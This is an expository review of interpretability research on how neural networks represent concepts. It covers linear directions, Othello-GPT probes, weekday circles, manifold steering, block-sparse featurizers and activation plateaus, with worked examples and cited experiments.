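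These networks show that superposition can happen under conditions that favour it. Elhage and colleagues chose features that were rare and mostly independent, and trained the network only to reproduce them. They thought it very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their set-up.

### Word analogies

The best-known evidence from real data comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector. If gender has a direction, the step from "man" to "woman" should be the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that king − man + woman lands near queen. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, solved about 75% of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30% of those in BATS, a larger collection.

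The lower figure shows that the success of a few famous examples is weak evidence about relations in general. It does not rule out a linear form for the remaining relations, because solving an analogy requires the step to be nearly the same for both pairs of words and the right word to be closer to the result than every other candidate. Frequency may explain part of the difference between relations. According to Lee and colleagues, two later language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, had a linear map from subject to object for relations whose members often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

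### The Othello board

A board game gives a cleaner test, because the correct description of each position is known. Othello is played on 64 squares by two players, black and white, who capture discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which seemed to be clear evidence that the model did not represent the board as directions.

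In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network to classify each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent or empty, rather than as black, white or empty.

| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
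| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game is correct 61.8% of the time, so the linear probes for colour had learned little. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The failure on colour is the same problem as "wig" and "leg". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A network with one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is has enough information to work out the colour, but no weighted sum of the two gives the answer. A non-linear probe can work out the colour from these directions itself, so its success was not evidence that the network stored colour in a non-linear form.

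Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a probe's direction to the activations to change how the network represented one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without this intervention and 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which adjusted activations step by step with a non-linear probe, left 0.12. When the intervention changed an occupied square to empty, the average was 0.02.

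Late in the game, the network often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, so the board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

### Directions in language models

Nobody has a list of correct concepts for a large language model, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in different languages. Its activation was highest only for the bridge, and weak for similar bridges and other San Francisco sights. When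 experimenters fixed the activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge.

The steering result shows that the direction affects the output rather than merely accompanying the concept. It is weaker evidence about how the network processes normal text, because steering used a value ten times the maximum, which normal text never produces. Experiments that push activations by smaller amounts, in special and random directions, test normal processing more directly.

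Some overlap between directions seems to carry meaning, rather than being only tolerable noise as in superposition. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions in two Llama models from pairs of opposites such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly. They placed 360 words along each direction and compared the positions with ratings on the same scales from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale. Scales that people treated as related also had directions separated by smaller angles.

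Steering a word along one direction moved the model's ratings on other scales, roughly in proportion to the overlap. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" tends to make it "soft" too. Three dimensions captured more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions had all been at right angles. Hinton's account of apes and onions would predict this, since related concepts share units and changing one affects the others. This makes it harder to adjust one concept at a time.

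### Do networks separate independent variables?

According to the parameter-sharing argument, a network would benefit from representing independent things separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers do this when trained only to predict the next token. They generated artificial data from five independent processes. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the combination of five symbols was encoded as one of 432 tokens. Nothing about the tokens themselves showed that they had parts.

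To predict well, a network has to track the hidden state of each of the five processes. Each state is three-dimensional, but tracking it takes only two numbers because they determine the third. Tracking the processes separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the combined scheme would have needed 135. The result was similar in networks with 480 dimensions, which had more than enough room for all 242.

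The five parts also lay nearly at right angles to one another. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the dimensions needed for each added up to 14, while all five together needed 12. If the parts had been exactly perpendicular, the two numbers would have matched.

In another experiment, they replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the best beliefs about the five processes are no longer independent, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. The networks still passed through a stage of using about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens they stayed close to ten, and with more noise they later spread into extra dimensions. Saving dimensions without losing accuracy cannot explain this, so training seems to favour separate representations even when they are slightly inaccurate.

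This strongly supports shared features over a separate region for each combination, at least in small networks and artificial data. It supports single directions less strongly, because each process took up a plane and the activations formed intricate patterns within it.

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) looked for the same separation in ten ordinary language models. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. The two variables were the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. For each variable, they found the plane through the average activations for its three values, removed that plane and trained a new linear probe on what remained.

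Removing the language plane destroyed 84% of the probe's above-chance accuracy on language, while removing the topic plane destroyed only 1.6% of it. Topic was harder to read even before any removal. Removing the topic plane destroyed 57% of the above-chance accuracy on topic, and removing the language plane destroyed 2.8%. The smallest angle between the two planes averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes, and each plane contained some information about the other variable. Real models seem to keep such variables separable without putting their planes at right angles.

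It is less clear whether the models use these planes. In 94% of cases, moving an activation from one average to another changed the value that a probe read. But when Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved the language variable from one sentence to two, the predicted text showed no consistent change beyond what a similar move in the topic plane produced. The models' predictions did depend on the position in the language schedule, so the models must use that information, whether or not they get it from these planes.

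### What could prove the hypothesis wrong

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, cannot be proved wrong. If a feature is curved, a defender of the weak form can reply that the hypothesis never covered that feature. In Lee and colleagues' view, the hypothesis becomes testable only once researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. The claim is then that some linear map predicts the feature from that layer's activations with an error below a stated limit. Showing that the network uses the feature also requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

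The Othello example shows why the feature has to be specified. In the same layers of the same network, the hypothesis fails for "black" and holds for "mine". Unlike the old description, Nanda and colleagues' new one correctly predicted that adding a single vector would change the legal moves the network gave. This answers the objection that they rescued the hypothesis by changing the question, because redefining a feature is fair when it leads to a new prediction that could have failed.

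The proposed definition also has a weakness, which follows from an example of Olah's. A purely local code with one neuron for each coloured shape has no feature for red, but a probe that adds up the neurons for red circles, red squares and red triangles will detect red perfectly. Red therefore counts as linearly represented, although the code shares nothing between combinations. Leaving combinations out of the probe's training, as in the test with the cube, distinguishes this code from one with a shared red direction. A probe trained on the local code without red triangles fails on them, because nothing in its training leads it to put weight on their neuron, while a probe trained the same way on the shared code succeeds.

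There is also a gap between the theory and the experiments. Several papers prove that certain concepts must have directions, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs apply only to a model's last layer. There, the score for each next word is the dot product of the activation *h* and that word's vector *u*. The difference between the scores for "king" and "queen" is *h*·(*u*(king) − *u*(queen)), so the model's preference between the two words depends only on the position of *h* along one direction. Earlier layers have no such formula, because non-linear steps lie between them and the output.

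The experiments mostly find the clearest directions in those earlier layers, which the proofs do not cover. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15, and several of the known non-linear representations come from last layers. Nobody has yet explained why linear structure tends to be clearest in the earlier layers.

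## Concepts as curves and multi-dimensional subspaces

The days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the claim that language models represent every feature as a direction. A line suits them badly because Tuesday is not a larger amount of anything than Monday, and the week has no natural end. The alternative is to treat a concept as a shape with coordinates inside it. The shape is bounded, like a region, and the position inside it can carry graded information, like the distance along a direction. A smooth curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold.

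The coordinates matter because a boundary alone gives little information about a concept. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) enclosed each of 1,000 visual concepts in a cone cut off at a minimum and a maximum length. About 94% of new images that showed a concept fell inside its cone, but in most of the models, nearly as many images that did not show it also fell inside.

### Seven days on a circle

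Suppose a model places the days at equal steps around a circle.

| Day | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Adding two days is then a rotation by 103 degrees, which takes (*x*, *y*) to (−0.22*x* − 0.97*y*, 0.97*x* − 0.22*y*). Apart from rounding, this takes Saturday to Monday, at (1, 0). The same formula works for every day. If the days were the numbers 1 to 7 on a line, Saturday plus two would be 8, and the model would need a special rule for the end of the week.

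No single direction preserves the order of the days. The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly breaks these ties but gives the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The order along every other direction also alternates between the two sides of the circle.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues define a feature as truly multi-dimensional if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as breeds of dog. The weekday circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, for example, because a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the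 second.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by the angles between them and examined the part of each activation that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they ranked 1,000 groups by how irreducible they were. The groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Few of the other high-ranking groups had a clear meaning, and the researchers could not tell whether interpretable multi-dimensional features are rare or their method missed them.

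They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

For the intervention, the team trained a linear probe to map the activation for the starting day to that day's place on the circle. They moved the activation to another day's place and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane was therefore nearly sufficient to set the model's starting day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

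A circle derived from the autoencoder's directions worked nearly as well and transferred better between layers. When the team used layer-8 circles to intervene at layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still changed the answers strongly, while the probe's had almost no effect. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane therefore divides into wedges, like those around the class means in neural collapse.

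These experiments changed the starting day, so they show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that the models add by rotating it.

### The mountain car

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that represents a car's position on a track along a curve, even though position is a single number and a straight line would be enough. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the model on a simple simulation in which a car rolls in a valley between two hills. Given a frame and an action, such as accelerating to the left, the model predicts the next frame. Its image encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the activations for neighbouring positions of the car lie next to one another along the curve.

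To test whether the model uses this string, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to it and moved an activation along the curve in small steps. The car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between the same two positions, the frames became garbled partway. Some straight lines also ran into another part of the string, and the car jumped to the corresponding place on the track.

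In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe a path of 20 points that should have taken the car up the hill from near the bottom of the valley. The frames from the straight route showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, then a sudden jump to the end. The researchers also report that the probabilities of different positions spread out along the straight route. This is weaker evidence than the frames, because they calculated the probabilities from the activation's distance to points on the curve, and any path that leaves the curve will tend to give that result.

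A curve can make a quantity easier for later layers to read than a straight line. For example, separating lukewarm water from cold and hot on a straight line takes two thresholds. If the line bends so that cold, lukewarm and hot lie at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), one threshold is enough, because only lukewarm has a second coordinate below 0.5. The experiment did not test whether this is why the model's representation is curved.

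### Steering along curves in language models

Wurgaft and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They steered between pairs of answers along both the curve and a straight line, with 50 points on each path.

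The most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. In a weekday example from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path led the model to predict words that are not days. The table shows how much the output probabilities on each path differed from the model's normal outputs.

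| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The geometry of the circle suggests why other words appear. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22). If each day's score is the dot product of the activation with that day's position, the highest scores at the midpoint are only 0.20, for Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas a day scores 1 at its own position on the circle. Words unrelated to days can then score higher than any day.

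The comparison favours the curve by construction, because the curve passes through the average activation for every answer, while the straight line includes only the two at its ends. A second experiment avoids this problem. The team started with a smooth path through the model's normal output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) of 0.77 compared with 0.42. The match was much looser for ages, with values of 0.47 and 0.24.

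The method also works with surfaces. The team placed 25 arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one. The model's activations for the words came to form a curved sheet. Steering along one of the sheet's two coordinates moved the predictions across the grid without moving them up or down. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes a similar experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, in which a language model read a series of integers. The model's estimates of the integers' mean and variance lay on a curved surface, and steering along this surface changed its estimate of the mean.

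### Block-sparse featurizers

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which concept to look for. Some of the team behind the Minkowski representation hypothesis have since developed a way to search for multi-dimensional concepts without labels. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each on its own low-dimensional shape. Their block-sparse featurizer resembles a sparse autoencoder but groups its directions into blocks of equal size. The basic version works as follows:

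1. A linear map turns the activation into one number for each direction in each block.
2. The featurizer computes the length of each block, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
3. It keeps a fixed number of the longest blocks and sets all the others to zero.
4. It multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation.

Suppose three blocks of two directions have the values (3, 4), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Their lengths are 5, 1 and about 1.4. If the featurizer keeps only the longest block, it keeps both 3 and 4. The length, 5, shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position of (3, 4) within the plane shows which version of the concept it is. The values can be negative, so a block can use its whole plane, whereas a ReLU would confine it to one quarter.

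Three versions of the block-sparse featurizer were tested on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. They recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder and about 38% for a method that describes activations as mixtures of local subspaces. The data matched the assumptions of block-sparse featurizers exactly, so this result shows that they work when those assumptions hold.

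For real activations, Fel and colleagues compared methods by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. They chose the accuracy by degrading activations from the image model DINOv3 until its performance suffered. Performance held up with about 20% of the variation removed for classification and about 10% for depth estimation. The description length includes the bits needed to encode which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

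Blocks save the most bits on the first part, identifying what is active. Choosing 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes log₂ C(4096, 8), or about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing 32 directions individually out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits. In DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity, and blocks of two to four directions were best. But this count treats every combination of directions as equally likely. A code that took advantage of directions usually occurring together would need fewer bits for them, so part of the saving comes from the counting method.

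Fel and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions each concept uses by computing stable rank, which divides a block's total variation by the variation along its strongest dimension. If the variation along four perpendicular dimensions is 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. The average levelled off at about three, even in blocks of 16, and they conclude that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

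Stable rank is an effective number of dimensions, and a block can use many more weakly. If one dimension has a variation of 1 and the other fifteen have 0.14 each, the stable rank is 3.1. A block might also combine several ordinary directions that often occur together. The reducibility test of Engels and colleagues could help to rule this out, but stable rank cannot.

Some blocks have an internal order that people can recognise. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) shows a block for arches in which the position changes smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top. In another test, the team rendered twelve objects while moving an artificial sun around them. The length of one block tracked the amount of sunlight on every object, and another block tracked the shadows.

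Curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1 provides a test on a feature that was already well understood. Earlier studies had found neurons that each detect curves within a narrow range of orientations, and a sparse autoencoder had filled some of the gaps between those ranges. A single block of 16 dimensions responded to curves of every orientation, and the position within the block gave the orientation. As a curve rotated through one full turn, the block's contribution went around a loop once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three patterns accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the contribution's variation.

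The double loop could explain why some of InceptionV1's neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. The curve block's three patterns need six dimensions, but its stable rank is only about 3.4 if each pattern divides its variation evenly between the two dimensions of its plane.

Fel and colleagues then used blocks to steer SDXL, an image generator. They asked it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at chosen values during four steps of generation. Different values produced pretzels with different twists, braids and knots. For hats and cups of coffee, they laid a two-dimensional grid over the block's activations and generated an image at each point. Neighbouring images were similar, with gradual changes in the brim of the hat or the pattern in the milk, but neither axis had a clear meaning. The images show that a block contains many versions of a concept.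 The researchers argued that steering this way should produce more natural images than steering along ordinary directions, because it stays among activations the model really produces, but they did not measure this. They also doubt that blocks would suit language or video as well as they suit images.

### Covering a curve with directions

Defenders of directions can reply that a large enough dictionary will reconstruct any curve. With 24 directions spaced 15 degrees apart around a circle, every point is within 7.5 degrees of one of them, so using only the nearest direction leaves an error of at most 13% of the radius (sin 7.5°). Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, using two at a time.

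Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes both of these solutions in sparse autoencoders trained on artificial shapes. It reports an intermediate solution in real models, where each direction covers part of a curve and overlaps with others. For example, one direction in a language model is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of a temperature curve. Grouping directions by when they are active together recovered whole curves in Llama 3.1 8B.

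The directions therefore help find a curve, but their individual labels can hide it. Goodfire lists 23 directions that together cover a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "door". Their labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Human evolutionary history", and none mentions rhyme. The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more generally that a dictionary is not an explanation if nobody can say what the arrangement of its directions means, including the order of the days around the circle.

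A broader form of the linear hypothesis allows for such shapes. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, describe an activation as a sum of ordinary directions plus a few multi-dimensional components. Engels and colleagues hold a similar view and call their circles linear, in the sense that each lies in a flat plane and adds to the rest of the activation. On this account, an activation is still a sum, but its terms need not all be one-dimensional.

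Mackey and colleagues also propose a way to separate the two kinds of component using the tangent space, the set of directions in which an activation can change slightly and still be one the network produces. For example, in the activation (1, 0, 3), the first two coordinates could lie on a circle and the third could be the strength of an ordinary concept. A small move around the circle is then in the direction (0, 1, 0), and a small change in the concept's strength is in the direction (0, 0, 1). Projecting the activation onto these two directions gives the ordinary part, (0, 0, 3), and subtracting that leaves the circular part, (1, 0, 0).

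They checked this on a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network used two circles for the addition. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. When they kept only the remainder, it could still add but reproduced the list far less accurately. A sparse autoencoder used 22 of its 28 directions to tile the two circles.

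In three language models, they then used a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. On most tasks, the tangent part alone gave readings at least as good as the full activation's. Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo-2 7B, the remainder gave better readings than the full activation, and in Llama-3.2 3B, both parts gave worse readings than the full activation.

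This suggests that most of the readable content is straight, but two properties of the test favour that result. The reading tool is a linear map, so it is best suited to linear content. The test also counts a cone as straight, because an activation on a cone's surface stays there when moved directly away from the tip. Engels and colleagues noted that the radius of the weekday circle varies with the intensity of the feature, so its full shape is closer to a cone. The test would treat a multi-dimensional feature like this as an ordinary direction.

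### Telling a curve from a row of points

A curve can be fitted through the activations for the seven weekdays even if the network doesn't use the positions between them. If it does use them, inputs with intermediate meanings should produce activations at those positions, and moving an activation there should produce intermediate behaviour. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested both predictions on the weekday circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

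There is only weak evidence that points between neighbouring days on the circle represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the circle, along the direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours.

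For sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. They moved towards the centre as the two days became more equally likely. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days alike. After the team subtracted these shifts, seven separate clusters remained.

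Moving activations around the circle at layer 2 also changed the later layers in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered. Few layers come after layer 28, so smooth steering there is weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

Part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, and weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to quantities that vary continuously. Curves in an image can have any orientation, and InceptionV1's curve block produces activations all the way round its loop, but Fel and colleagues did not steer these activations to see how later layers respond. The mountain-car model passes both tests, because its activations fill the string and points between two positions produce frames with the car in between.

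## Does a network respond to an activation's region or to its direction?

When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle at an early layer, the later layers changed in steps, with flat stretches separated by sharp changes. The region view predicts this pattern, while the direction view predicts steady change.

A language model's output probabilities are poor evidence of whether it responds to an activation's region or to its direction, because the model's last step can produce flat stretches by itself. That step turns a score for each possible next word into a probability. Suppose there are only two possible words, and moving an activation along a direction steadily raises the second word's score relative to the first from −6 to 6. For a relative score of *s*, the second word's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.2% at −6, 5% at −3, 50% at 0, 95% at 3 and 99.8% at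 6.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a general version of this. In a simplified model that is linear up to the last step, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. They found mostly S-shaped curves in real language models too. The direction view also predicts such a curve, so activations in a late layer, before the model computes any probabilities, provide better evidence for regions.

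### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel reported plateaus around the activations of GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They rotated activations from an early layer towards random directions, keeping their length the same. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random points drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateaus.

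Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for error correction. Networks that compute in superposition, where concepts overlap, should need it because small errors from the overlap could otherwise build up from layer to layer. A reader objected that plateaus don't require superposition, since many slightly different inputs call for the same output and any model that behaves correctly should therefore ignore small changes. Heimersheim accepted this but thought the results still required some form of error correction.

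In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of plateaus. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each, *A* for one prompt and *B* for the other. They then replaced *A* with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the line from *A* to *B*, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final layer's activation had moved.

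One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "very" replaced by "in". The final layer hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts ended in similar words, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost steadily.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a region. However, they divided each distance by the total distance between the two outputs, so a straight line on their graph shows that the output changed at a steady rate but not whether the total change was small. The direction view also predicts a steady rate, so the dissimilar prompts are stronger evidence for regions.

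The team then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In models with random weights, the change was nearly steady. Plateaus, unlike polytopes, therefore result from training.

Plateaus also seem to be much larger than polytopes. On a path between dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output usually jumped only once, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. Gates control how much of a signal passes through a feed-forward block, and each time one changes sign, the path crosses at least one polytope boundary. Janiak and colleagues did not directly measure the size or number of plateaus. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

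*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports a smoother transition. The experimenters asked Llama 3 whether a fruit was red, replacing the fruit's name with blends of the embeddings for apples and bananas. The answer shifted gradually from "yes" to "no" as the blend changed. Apples and bananas are fairly similar inputs, so this fits the results for mist and dust. It also shows that edges vary in sharpness, though even the sharpest is a steep slope rather than a break, because a network computes a continuous function.

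### How an edge forms

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the edges through the layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and made the edge between them steeper. The sharpness of the edge depended mainly on how many layers separated the changed activation from the measured effect. This would explain why Gupta and colleagues saw smoother changes when they moved the weekday activations at layer 28 instead of layer 2.

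Small effects can add up across layers. Suppose each layer takes a point that is a fraction *t* of the way from *A* to *B* and moves it to 3*t*² − 2*t*³, which is slightly closer to the nearer end. A point 40% of the way along moves to 35% after one layer, 28% after two, 20% after three, 10% after four and 3% after five. A point that starts at 60% ends at 97%. The midpoint stays where it is, but each layer spreads points very close to it about 1.5 times further apart, so after five layers they are about 7.6 times as far apart as they were at the start.

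To find out which part of a layer has this effect, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the outputs of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks at their average over the path. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without the usual normalisation step had almost the same plateaus as the original.

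Neurons also switched on or off more often per unit of distance at the edges than elsewhere on the path. The increase was fairly consistent across layers and clearer than the small difference in boundary density that Black and colleagues found between classes. This suggests grouping the polytopes within one plateau into a single larger region.

Classifiers have a similar structure. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found that training stretches the space around the boundaries between classes, so a small step there changes the activations more than the same step elsewhere. The edge of a plateau in a language model may be such a boundary, between different next-token predictions.

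A different form of correction happens between neighbouring layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. They suggest this helps explain why steering often needs very large pushes.

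However, this correction is unlikely to be the main cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 and Phi models have plateaus without this pattern of correction. Gemma models do have it, but they were the exception in Janiak and colleagues' study.

### Comparing directions with their mixtures

A steep threshold along a single direction can also produce two flat stretches with a jump between them, so this pattern alone doesn't show whether directions matter. Researchers can test that by comparing how far an activation can move in different directions before it leaves its plateau.

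Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing an activation towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output sooner than pushing it towards a random point. They took this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions. But the direction from an activation *x* to a target *t* is *t* − *x*, so each push also removed some of the original activation, which makes the comparison easy to misread.

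Lee and Heimersheim (2024) avoided this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* by pushing an activation along the difference between two other activations. Differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between random points with matching statistics. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of the same directions. They used contrastive directions, which come from two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Their procedure for a pair of directions was as follows:

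1. They took activations from an early layer for 30 unrelated prompts and rotated them towards one direction, keeping their length the same.
2. They measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved and took the median over the prompts.
3. They recorded the smallest rotation that moved this later layer by more than a set threshold, which they call the plateau-breaking angle.
4. They repeated this for the other direction and for a range of mixtures of the two.

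Let *x* be the part of a push along the first direction and *y* the part along the second, with each measured in units of the push that breaks the plateau on its own. (The size of a push is proportional to the sine of the angle.) The points where the plateau breaks then closely fit the curve

*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1.

The exponent *p* describes the shape of the plateau's edge. If *p* is 2, the edge is a circle, because *x*² + *y*² is the squared length of the push. A mixture of the two chosen directions then leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone, and so does every other direction in their plane. If *p* is above 2, the edge bulges out from the circle towards the corners of a square, so a mixture has to go further to leave the plateau.

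For an even mixture, *x* and *y* are equal, so the plateau breaks when 2*x*ᵖ = 1. The push then has length √2 × *x*, which gives the following values.

| Exponent *p* | Length of an even mixture that breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 2.4 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 1.41 |

With an infinite exponent, the edge is a square. The plateau breaks only when the push along one direction reaches that direction's threshold, regardless of the push along the other.

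Without the rescaling, a *p* of 2 gives an ellipse, so the network can be more sensitive to some directions than others. But an ellipsoid has only one axis per dimension, too few to single out all the directions that superposition would pack into the space. Some mixtures of two concepts the network is very sensitive to would also have more effect than the direction of a concept it is less sensitive to. Error correction that lets features through and suppresses everything else therefore needs *p* above 2.

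For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, *p* was 2.40. The table gives the results for every pair of directions tested in that model.

| Type of direction | Mean *p* | Median *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
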